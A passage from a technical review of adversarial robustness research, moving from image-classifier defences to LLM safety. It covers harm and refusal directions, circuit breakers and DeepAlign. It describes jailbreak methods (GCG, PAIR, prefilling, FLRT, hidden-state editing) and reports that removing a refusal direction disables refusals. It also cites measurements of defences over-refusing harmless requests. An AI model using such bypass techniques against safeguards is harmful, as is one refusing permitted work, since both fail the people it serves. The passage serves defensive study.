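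Suppose the classes are 10 units apart and an attack can move features by 6. The guarantee requires a gap of more than 12. If the network multiplies all its features by ten, the gap grows to 100 and the loss falls steeply, but the attack can now move features by 60 and the guarantee requires a gap of more than 120. The network is no safer, even though the classes look much better separated. Adversarial training avoids this problem because its loss includes the attacked images.

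### When the attack fails but the weakness remains

The early evaluation went wrong partly because its attacks were too weak. A common cause of weak attacks is gradient masking, in which a defence leaves nearby adversarial examples in place but makes the gradient a poor guide to them. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find them, and the tester records high robust accuracy for a classifier that is still easy to fool.

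In the simplest case, multiplying a classifier's scores by a large constant can stop a gradient-based attack without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Suppose the score for "cat" is 5 higher than the score for "dog", which gives "dog" a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying every score by 100 lowers that probability to about e^(−500), which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual classification loss then vanishes too, so the attack can't use it to decide how to change the image.

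Croce and Hein found this effect in a published classifier. An attack on the usual loss left its accuracy at about 80%, almost the same as with no attack, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40%. Dividing the scores by a constant restored useful gradients.

The prototype defence's accuracy under attack also depended on the attack's step size. It was 17.04% under ordinary PGD with small steps and fell to 4.39% when the steps were twenty times larger. Steps that large made the attack weaker on most of the other models.

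Mustafa and colleagues looked for gradient masking in their defence and concluded that it had none. A common check is whether an attack that doesn't use gradients beats those that do, which would suggest that the gradients are misleading. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left the prototype defence at 33.91% accuracy, so the gradient attacks were far stronger. The network passes this check even though attacks could make it misclassify almost every image it had classified correctly.

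Other classifiers were also less robust than reported. Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random classifiers, most of them from papers at leading conferences, and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

### Classifiers at many layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, observed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the features at intermediate layers still look mostly like those of a dog. They therefore attached a linear classifier to each of several layers, trained these classifiers jointly, and combined their predictions.

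Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker succeed by fooling one layer strongly enough to outweigh the rest. CrossMax instead starts by shifting each layer's scores so that its highest-scoring class is at zero. It then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gives it. Finally, it ranks the layers' scores for each class and uses a lower-ranked one, the third highest in the released code, so that no single layer can decide the outcome. The network also receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

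Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. These results would have matched the best defences on CIFAR-10 and beaten them on CIFAR-100. They used AutoAttack, the test that exposed the prototype defence's weakness.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and designed an attack specifically for it. The networks behind the 72% figure were not public, and the version they trained had 62% accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows the remaining accuracy on 100 test images. Each attack from PGD to the longer attack builds on the one in the row above.

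| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Aimed at a plain average of the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Longer attack with a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this and a second custom attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fourth row is the most informative. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, found images that fooled the averaged version, and tested them on the real defence. This attack worked better than one aimed directly at the real defence, which means that CrossMax had been keeping gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples that existed. It probably did so because the score it picks for a class can come from a different layer after every step of the attack, so the attacker's objective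 keeps changing.

They also ran a test that can expose a weak attack even when nobody knows how robust the defence is. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the allowed limit, then ran the original attack. It should have succeeded every time but succeeded only 60% of the time.

The final figures come from only 100 images, so they could easily be off by several points, but chance can't explain a fall of about 50 points. Fort found a more serious problem in the first version of the re-evaluation. Its attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the pixel limit from the previous stage's result instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. The figures here come from the corrected version, for which Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program.

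The defence retains a little robustness, since an ordinary network would score about zero. But the noise and the multiple resolutions may be responsible, so this doesn't show that the intermediate classifiers help.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". They proposed that a model with this property would also be robust. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some of the changes were recognisable but found that the network was still easy to fool, so recognisable changes do not guarantee robustness.

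### Fooling one layer or all of them

The original observation about dogs and cars may well be correct. It describes what happens when the attacker is trying to fool only the last layer. If c_i is the classifier at layer i and N is the last layer, that attacker maximises

L(c_N(x + δ), y)

Nothing in this objective rewards changing the earlier classifiers' answers, so it isn't surprising that they often stay the same. The attack by Zhang and colleagues instead maximises the loss of the average:

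L(average of all c_i(x + δ), y)

The gradient now includes every layer's classifier. Disagreement between layers when an attacker targets only the output is weak evidence that they would resist an attacker who targets all of them.

A simplified example shows how much protection disagreement between classifiers could add. Suppose there are three classifiers, and fooling any one of them takes a change of length 2 in its own direction. If the three directions are at right angles, an attack on the last classifier doesn't affect the other two. An attacker can still fool all three by adding the changes together, and the total length is only √(2² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.5. A tester who tried only the attack on the last classifier might wrongly conclude that the other two are immune.

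Three independent classifiers make the attack about 1.7 times as hard. If all three depend on one copied signal, the same change to the image fools them all, and the extra classifiers add nothing. Real resistance would require each classifier to be hard to fool even when the attacker targets it directly. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many individual layers their images fooled, so their result shows only that the combined decision failed.

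### Hidden-layer training alongside adversarial training

Training hidden layers has worked better as an addition to adversarial training. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, a network trained with a version of adversarial training that extends to hidden layers has a robust accuracy of 49.12% on CIFAR-10. Another network, trained with an added loss on the distances between features, scores 47.41%. The same type of network scores 44.04% with standard adversarial training. These gains are modest, and the networks may differ in other ways, so the leaderboard alone can't show that the hidden-layer objectives caused them.

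The overall pattern was the same in April 2026. The top entry, at 73.71%, was a large adversarially trained network that had used 300 million extra synthetic images in training. The prototype defence was still near the bottom at 0.28%, three places above an ordinary network with no defence.

### What carries over to language models

The warning about testing carries over most directly to language models. If developers train a model to mark harm at twenty layers, testers should search for inputs that fool all twenty layers and the output at once. Showing that the middle layers still mark harm when an existing jailbreak fools the output isn't enough, because the jailbreak's designer had no reason to fool those layers. Testers can also borrow the idea of planting a weakness in the model and checking whether their attack finds it.

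These numbers don't apply to language models. An image attacker has to stay within a few steps of the original pixel values, while someone attacking a language model can write anything, including a long story or a conversation over many turns. Text has no agreed ε, so training on the worst input within a fixed distance has no exact equivalent. But gradients are harder to use on text, because words can't change gradually the way pixels can. A failed attack on a language model may therefore be even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier.

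Testers also always know the correct label for a slightly altered image, because a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. A reworded request may have become harmless, and people can disagree about whether it has. The attacker also has to achieve more. Any wrong label counts as a success against an image classifier, but a jailbreak has to get past the refusal and leave the model able to give a useful harmful answer. An input that scrambles the hidden states enough to hide the harm might also ruin the answer. Internal safety losses may therefore have an advantage that the image defences lacked, provided that the model needs the same information to recognise harm as to produce it.

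## Where do language models already represent harm, and where do they decide to refuse?

The possible benefit of a safety loss on a hidden layer depends on what safety information the model's hidden states already contain after pretraining and ordinary safety training, which layers contain it, and whether it affects the model's answers.

### Estimating a direction and testing it

Most of this research starts from a subtraction. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the hidden state at one layer and one token position, and average the states within each set. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

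v = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / ‖m_harmful − m_harmless‖

Dividing by the length of the difference makes v exactly one unit long. *HARC* uses 300 prompts of each kind.

Suppose hidden states have only three dimensions, and the averages are (4, 5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To score a new prompt, we multiply its hidden state by v, dimension by dimension, and add up the results. A state of (3, 4, 7) scores 5.0, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 6.4 than to the harmless average's 1.4, so this simple probe would label the prompt harmful.

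An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The direction may also measure something other than harm. *HARC* takes its harmful prompts from a list of short harmful instructions and its harmless ones from a collection of chat dialogues, so its direction could partly measure style.

A causal test changes the hidden state h and checks whether the model's behaviour changes too. To delete a direction, given by a unit vector v, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along it, leaving h − (h·v)v. If v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), this turns (3, 4, 7) into (0, 0, 7). To strengthen the direction, they add a multiple of v to h, a method called steering. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes both tests. Deleting one direction at every layer and token position effectively disabled chat models' refusals on 100 harmful instructions,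 and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

Models mostly refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so a direction estimated this way could represent either harm or refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

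The researchers read the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds a few tokens to close the user's turn. These added tokens seemed important because removing them could make a model stop refusing a request.

Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, so harmful instructions that the model accepted were close to harmful ones that it refused. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the accepted harmful instructions were close to the accepted harmless ones. The researchers therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

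Adding either direction to a harmless prompt can make a model refuse, so the refusal rate alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues added a question after the instruction that asked whether following it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the affirmative answer now indicated harm. The table shows their two examples.

| Instruction | No steering | Steering on harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
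|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict in both cases. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" in both, even where "No" meant that making a bomb was harmless. The refusal direction seems to make words that sound like a refusal more likely, whatever they mean in context. But "No" is an ordinary answer in this task, so the test gives clearer evidence about the harmfulness direction than about what the refusal direction represents.

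The two signals also respond differently to attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also hardly changed the harmfulness signal. A detector based on that signal performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content.

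*HARC* finds that in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and most different between layers 20 and 28. It would therefore be hard for a loss at layer 12 to change one direction without changing the other.

### How deep is harm readable?

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on every layer of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model with four billion parameters. They used seven safety datasets of prompts and answers and measured performance with macro-F1. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the probe flags. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes so that the larger class doesn't dominate.

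Probes on the middle layers scored highest, peaking at around 79%. Combining features from all layers raised the score to 86.7%, though some of this gain may come from using a nonlinear classifier, since the single-layer probes were linear. For comparison, a guard model fine-tuned from the same Qwen model to label content safe or unsafe scored 83.4%.

A small share of the features held most of the information. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Jiao and colleagues scored 84.0% with 571 features and 85.7% with all 32,706.

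*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in seven open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Probes at 50% to 70% of a model's depth often had a probability above 0.9 of scoring a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

In Qwen3-4B, harmful prompts were already easy to separate from harmless ones after the first layer. At that point the model has combined information from different words only once, so the separation probably depends heavily on vocabulary. The training data may have made this easier. The harmful examples were captions of sexually explicit images and the harmless ones described scenes at home, although the researchers matched their structure to reduce superficial differences.

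Harm is also readable when it lies in an AI agent's actions. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, probed Qwen3-4B on agent trajectories, which are records of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results. Macro-F1 on validation data peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and was 79.0 at the last layer. The middle layer's advantage was therefore real but small, and nearly all the readable information was still there at the end. (On benchmarks that the researchers left out of training, the probe averaged only 62.6.)

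Their comparison of matched pairs gives stronger evidence that information can be present inside a model but missing from its output. The two trajectories in each pair had the same messages and the same final action. They differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which made the action unsafe in one of them. Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe trajectory the higher risk score, yet a direction taken from the guards' internal representations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. The signal was strongest in intermediate layers and weakened towards the last layer.

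Jiao and Anderson then made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called. The internal direction now did little better than chance, so it wasn't just detecting edited descriptions.

They also found that the directions for this kind of harm and for openly harmful content were almost at right angles, and that a direction for one was less accurate on the other. Training with a safety loss only on harmful text might therefore do little to stop an agent from misusing a tool.

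### Does refusal depend on a single layer?

The 2024 experiment deleted a direction everywhere at once, which leaves open how many layers refusal depends on. A researcher tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and described the results in a forum post. Deleting the direction at one layer at a time had the largest effect at layer 12. The researcher then compared three broader deletions on 100 harmful prompts:

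| Deletion | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, deleted at every layer | 97% |
| Each layer's own direction, deleted at that layer | 97% |
| The same, but with layer 12 left alone | 98% |

An answer counted as a refusal if a simple text search found a refusal phrase in it. The model had actually complied in the few answers this search flagged in the first two tests.

The forum post concludes that many layers carry refusal redundantly and no single layer is necessary. Leaving layer 12 intact did not preserve the model's refusals. But the residual stream carries layer 12's output to layer 13, where the third test deletes a direction that may be very similar to layer 12's. A single signal copied from layer to layer would therefore give much the same result. To show that layers contribute to refusal independently, a researcher would have to block one layer's contribution,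 confirm that it doesn't reappear in later layers, and check whether the other layers still produce a refusal.

Deleting layer 12's direction at every layer reduced the model's preference for refusal words much more than deleting each layer's own direction did, with a refusal score of −3.67 compared with about −1. This might be because the harmfulness and refusal directions are so similar at layer 12 that the deletion removes information about harm as well as the push to refuse.

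In the reverse test, adding the direction from layer 12 made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless prompts while its answers stayed coherent. When the researcher rescaled the direction and added it more strongly, the model only repeated the word "prohibited". Adding a direction too strongly can break a model in a way that resembles refusal, so causal tests must also check the quality of the answers.

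These results come from one model, and other training methods may spread refusal differently. They do show that refusal can involve many layers and still be easy to remove for someone who can edit hidden states, since removing it takes only a subtraction at each layer and no retraining.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals caused by a missing ability or an unclear request. Steering with any of these directions had much the same effect: models refused more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones. But deleting a direction left other components of refusal in place.

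### Models that reason before they answer

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can decide to refuse at many more token positions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such models. Fixing the text of the reasoning made refusals vary much less between attempts, so much of the decision must happen while the model reasons. In models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused.

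Yamaguchi and colleagues found that deleting a refusal direction made these models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and noticeably damaged general abilities. This is encouraging for robustness, but it may only mean that one direction is a poorer summary of a decision that forms over many tokens.

The refusal signal can also fall just before a model answers. *Refusal in Language Models* found the refusal direction in models that answer immediately, whereas *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks a refusal probe's score through the whole reasoning text. In models that did badly on safety benchmarks, the score stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the reasoning, then fell abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no fall.

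The fall happens among the formatting tokens that separate the reasoning from the answer. In chat models, too, Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at formatting tokens just before the answer. A safety loss applied at every layer, but only to the tokens of the user's request, would miss these formatting tokens.

### How harm directions form during training

Another forum post traces the origin of harm directions through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from near the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. It estimates directions at layer 15 for seven categories of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations, by contrasting about 1,000 harmful prompts per category with a fixed set of ordinary instructions.

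The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even in an untrained model. An untrained model can't represent harm, so the directions must have picked up words and sentence patterns that differed between the datasets. In a stricter test, the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the harmful content replaced. The untrained model scored close to chance on this test, and the scores rose during training. That rise is better evidence that pretraining teaches a model something about harm.

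The seven harm categories never merged into one direction. Violence, financial crime, drugs and other non-violent crime stayed close together, while privacy violations stayed apart. Most of this arrangement settled within the first few thousand training steps. Some of it was already present in the untrained network, so shared vocabulary probably explains part of it.

The largest change came at the start of post-training, when developers first fine-tuned the model on example instructions and answers. To see what had changed, the researchers took directions from different stages of training and used them to steer the finished chat model. The earliest directions did not reliably control refusal and often made the output incoherent. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest effects of the expected kind, and directions from post-training had strong effects.

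One explanation is that pretraining builds a representation of harm and post-training makes refusal much more sensitive to it. However, directions from late checkpoints might work better only because those checkpoints' weights are closer to the finished model's.

Adding a harm direction could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only slightly from its normal 31% on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Harm along this direction is apparently enough to trigger refusal, but refusal also has other causes.

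### Recognising harm without refusing

*HARC* measures the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak. The table shows how each kind affects these signals at layer 27, first on the prompt and then over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Both signals in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
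| B | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| C | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Jailbreak A is the clearest case of a model representing harm but not refusing. The harm signal is present before the answer begins, but the refusal signal isn't. With jailbreaks A and B, both signals are strong while the model is writing the harmful answer, but it keeps writing. *HARC* attributes this to the refusal signal coming too late to change the answer.

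B is harder to explain because the refusal signal was active in the prompt and the model still complied. Either the signal was too weak or something later overrode it, so a high score on the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap on a larger scale. Some changes to the wording of harmful prompts reduced refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of mid-layer probes by only 6%. They conclude that safety training acts mainly on late layers, which an attack can override without removing the signal in earlier layers. Alternatively, the probes may rely on vocabulary and keep flagging changed prompts that still contain the words of the original request.

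*Knowing without Acting* (2026) tests the connection between recognising harm and refusing. The researchers disabled the attention heads that carried the refusal signal. (Attention heads are units that work in parallel within an attention step.) They then added the direction for recognising harm at up to 20 times its basic strength. The refusals didn't come back at any strength tested.

That experiment deliberately cuts the connection, whereas a jailbreak may only weaken it. Zhao and colleagues showed that adding the harmfulness direction to an intact model causes refusals. A stronger harm signal can therefore help as long as the connection still works.

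But a label loss doesn't necessarily strengthen the signal that the connection uses, because it rewards any change to the hidden state that helps the classifier. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the later layers respond to harm only along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Training could reduce the loss by encoding harm in the third dimension, which those layers ignore. A probe would then detect harm more accurately, but the model would refuse only as often as before.

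For jailbreaks like A, then, a loss that only makes harm easier to read from the model's intermediate representations may fix the wrong problem, because the model already represents the harm. The model needs training that connects this information to refusal, both before it starts answering and while it is writing the answer.

### When the harm signal itself weakens

Jailbreaks B and C don't fit this diagnosis, because they suppress the harm signal in the prompt. With C, the signal is only moderate even during the answer. In these cases, the model might need better recognition of harm.

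He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, found a similar variety in older models. They trained probes on pairs of harmful and safe prompts, such as a request to steal personal information and a request to protect it. In Llama-2-7B, the probes were close to 99% accurate from about layer 10. The researchers then tested the probes on seven kinds of jailbreak. The probes classified most of them as safe in the first ten or so layers. They classified some as harmful by the final layers, but others as safe throughout.

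Those probes may have measured refusal rather than harm. He et al. read the last token of each prompt, where the refusal signal may form. When they converted two of their three kinds of probe direction into words, they got terms such as "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" and "cannot" at the other. A jailbreak that looked safe at every layer might therefore have removed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. *HARC* avoids some of this ambiguity by measuring harm at the end of the user's instruction, and it still finds the harm signal suppressed in B and C.

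Attackers can also target the harm signal. Liu and colleagues used full knowledge of their detector to search for inputs that would make harmful prompts look harmless to it. The search always succeeded against a probe on a single layer, taking 13 steps on average. It succeeded on at most 58% of prompts against a detector that combined several layers, because changes that lowered the score at one layer often raised it at another.

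These failures need different training. For A, developers can strengthen the connection between two signals the model already has. That won't work well for C, because the model has so little harm signal to connect. *HARC* reports that its own loss, which trains the two signals to rise together on harmful inputs, received almost no gradient from prompts like these. A label loss doesn't have this problem, since its gradient is largest when the classifier is wrong. But the training data would have to include such prompts with the correct label, and developers can only label the kinds of attack they know about.

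## What happens when a safety loss acts on hidden states at a few chosen layers?

An attacker can disguise a harmful request in many ways, but any useful answer to it has to contain much the same dangerous content. A safety loss can therefore target the hidden states that produce the answer, so developers don't have to anticipate every disguise. Zou and colleagues used this idea to develop circuit breakers in 2024. Their main technique, representation rerouting, applies its loss at two layers.

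### How representation rerouting works

Training uses two copies of the same chat model. One copy stays frozen and supplies the original hidden states for comparison. The other has small sets of extra weights, called adapters, in layers 0 to 20, and training changes only these. The loss applies to the hidden states at layers 10 and 20 of a 32-layer model.

At each step, both copies read text from a harmful set and a retain set. The harmful set contains short harmful requests with harmful answers, all written by an uncensored model. A model that refuses well rarely enters the hidden states that produce a harmful answer, so Zou and colleagues also included harmful answers without the requests that led to them. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so its retain set also contains refusals, to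 preserve that ability.

On the harmful set, the loss is

L_harm = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

where h_old is the frozen copy's hidden state for a token and h_new is the trained copy's state for the same token. The two copies start out identical, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. Suppose h_old is (3, 4) and training has moved h_new to (4, 3). The cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the loss is still 0.96. If h_new reaches (3, −4), the cosine is (9 − 16)/25 = −0.28 and the loss is zero. From there the loss has no gradient.

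The cosine ignores length, so a state of (40, 30) has the same loss as (4, 3). Harmful states often became much longer after training, although the loss doesn't reward this.

On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two states, ‖h_old − h_new‖, which penalises changes in both direction and length. The total at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_harm + α(t/2T) × L_retain

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on the harmful set starts at about 10 and falls to 5, while the weight on the retain set rises from near zero to 5. Training therefore concentrates at first on disrupting the harmful states, then increasingly on preserving the others. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

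This loss doesn't train the model to write any particular response instead. The layers above 20 keep their old weights and receive states pointing in a direction they were never trained to use, so the answer may become incoherent. Zou and colleagues therefore checked for high perplexity as well as refusal phrases when counting refusals.

They also checked where the intervention took effect. They gave both copies of Llama 3 the opening of an answer about making an illegal drug and compared their hidden states layer by layer. From layer 10 upwards, the states diverged sharply while the models were still reading that opening. At layer 5, below the first supervised layer, the states hardly differed.

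### What the 2024 experiments found

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The table shows the success rates of some of these attacks. GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The embedding attack optimises the vectors that enter the first layer, without finding words that produce them.

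| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
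| Edited hidden states | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The adversarially trained model was trained against GCG and resisted it slightly better than the circuit-breaker model did, but its protection carried over poorly to PAIR and prefilling. Circuit breakers helped against every attack in the table, although their training included no attacks. The prefilling result fits the design especially well, because a prefilled opening gets past the first refusal but its harmful content is still represented in the hidden states, where the loss acts.

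The side effects looked small. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation rated out of ten, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Its refusal rate on 500 ordinary, non-toxic user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

Zou and colleagues also used PGD to attack a version of Mistral that accepts images. They let each pixel change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for image classifiers, and circuit breakers cut compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. This supports the idea that causing a jailbreak is harder than causing a misclassification. But they only optimised the image to make the model begin by agreeing. They didn't optimise it to restore the hidden states that circuit breakers had moved, so the result is little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who did.

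Two further experiments help show what kind of representation the loss acted on. In one, the researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and tested every model on all six. Protection was strongest in the category a model was trained on, and in the other categories it depended on how close they were to that one. A model trained on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities transferred better than one trained on cybercrime. If the loss had acted on a fully general representation of harm, both models would have transferred well.

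In the other experiment, Zou and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained a probe on the same harmful and retain sets. They ran the probe on every token of the answer and replaced the answer with a refusal as soon as the probe flagged a token. They set the threshold so that the probed model over-refused about as often as the circuit-breaker models.

| Defence | Mistral, average of five tests | Llama 3, average of five tests |
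|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The better probe achieved about 95% of the reduction in Mistral and 87% in Llama 3. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about harm that the original models already had, combined with a rule to act on it throughout the answer. However, the comparison may overstate how well the probes work, because the attacks weren't designed to evade them.

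Later tests by outside researchers broke circuit-breaker models much more often than these figures would suggest.

### Circuit breakers as a baseline

Zhang, Liu and colleagues presented DeepAlign, another defence that trains hidden states, at the security conference NDSS in 2026. An earlier round of its evaluation covered six attacks and used circuit breakers as a baseline. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 520 harmful requests, followed by refusal rates on harmless but toxic-sounding requests from OR-Bench.

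| Test | No added defence | Circuit breakers | DeepAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.15% | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| DRA | 93.65% | 0% | 0% |
| CipherChat | 16.54% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 30.19% | 1.73% | 0.77% |
| CodeAttack | 89.81% | 45.19% | 0% |
| SCAV | 66.92% | 59.23% | 7.88% |
| FLRT | 94.61% | 80.96% | 5.96% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench | 11.89% | 53.69% | 10.09% |
| Refusals, hard subset of OR-Bench | 84.53% | 99.17% | 81.50% |

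Circuit breakers fully resisted DRA, which disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, and CipherChat, which uses codes such as Morse. They failed against about half of the CodeAttack prompts, which present the request as a program to complete. The harmful content in these answers can begin almost 200 tokens in, after harmless-looking code. The harmful training set contained plain requests and answers, so training may not have covered this case.

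The other two failures involve attacks that target hidden states. SCAV edits them directly. FLRT fine-tunes a copy of the target model to be malicious, then searches for a prompt that gives the real model hidden states similar to the copy's. If circuit breakers block some hidden states that lead to a harmful answer, FLRT can search for others that the later layers can still turn into a harmful answer.

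FLRT's 81% is not directly comparable to the single-digit rates from 2024, because the search ran for up to 3,000 steps per request, checked for harmful output every five steps, and counted one harmful answer at any check as a success. It measures what a persistent attacker with access to the weights can achieve. DeepAlign was tested with the same procedure.

Circuit breakers raised refusals on OR-Bench more than fourfold, even though Zou and colleagues had put harmless requests that sound dangerous into their retain set. In a circuit-breaker version of Llama 2 that the DeepAlign researchers built with the released code, refusals rose from 17.10% to 31.09%. That count included unrelated or garbled answers, which circuit breakers are prone to produce. These answers belong in the total because they help a user with a harmless question no more than a refusal does.

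### DeepAlign: turning back in the middle of an answer

DeepAlign starts from Zhang and colleagues' finding that hidden states for harmful and safe answers become harder to tell apart as a long answer proceeds, which forces the model to decide early whether to comply.

To measure this, the researchers rewrote harmful requests into benign counterparts and applied the same jailbreaks to both, so that the harmful and harmless conversations had the same disguise. They then trained a separate linear probe for every layer and token position to tell the two apart. In the original model, the probes became less accurate after the answer moved from restating the task to giving actual instructions, which is where detecting harm matters most. For answers obtained with FLRT, this shift came around the 16th token.

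However, the model may still have this information. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn can restore a strong safety signal at any point in an answer. The model can still judge harmfulness when the format prompts it to, but the tokens in the middle of a harmful answer may not carry that judgement. DeepAlign is meant to put it into those ordinary tokens.

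Each training example pairs a harmful request q with a harmful answer a, and a benign version of that request, q′, with a safe, relevant answer a′. For instance, a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house might become a question about making a house harder to break into. The model being trained reads q, then the first few tokens of a, then most of a′. The answer therefore switches from harmful to safe partway through, as developers want the model's own answers to do.

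A frozen copy of the model supplies two reference states. H_safe comes from the benign request followed by its safe answer. H_bad comes from the spliced text. Their difference defines a safe direction, and the detoxify loss rewards the trained model's state H for pointing that way:

L_detoxify = −α cos(H, H_safe − H_bad) − β cos(H, H_safe − H_bad)

The α term covers the last few harmful tokens before the response switches to safe text, and the β term covers the safe tokens after the switch. The loss excludes earlier harmful tokens because the model has to detect that its answer so far is harmful in order to make the switch.

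Suppose H_safe is (1, 4) and H_bad is (4, 0), so the safe direction is (−3, 4). A state still at (4, 0) has a cosine of −0.6 with that direction, so its loss is 0.6 if the weight is 1. Moving to (1, 4), the state of a perfectly safe answer, lowers the loss to about −0.63. But the loss only reaches its minimum of −1 at a state such as (−3, 4), which overshoots the safe state and may not correspond to any sensible text. This may be why about 0.5% of DeepAlign's answers contained nonsense.

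The retain loss keeps the model's states on benign conversations aligned with those of the frozen copy:

L_retain = −cos(H_frozen, H_trained)

Both of DeepAlign's losses use the hidden states after the last layer, but training changes only layers 21 to 30. The "few chosen layers" here are therefore the ones being trained. In representation rerouting, they are the layers where the losses apply, 10 and 20, and training changes every layer up to 20. DeepAlign leaves the lower layers unchanged partly so that the upper ones still receive information about harm.

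### Which parts of DeepAlign matter?

The DeepAlign researchers retrained Llama 3 with parts of the loss removed or changed. The results are direct evidence on whether the model learns a robust representation or a refusal shortcut. The FLRT column is based on 100 requests.

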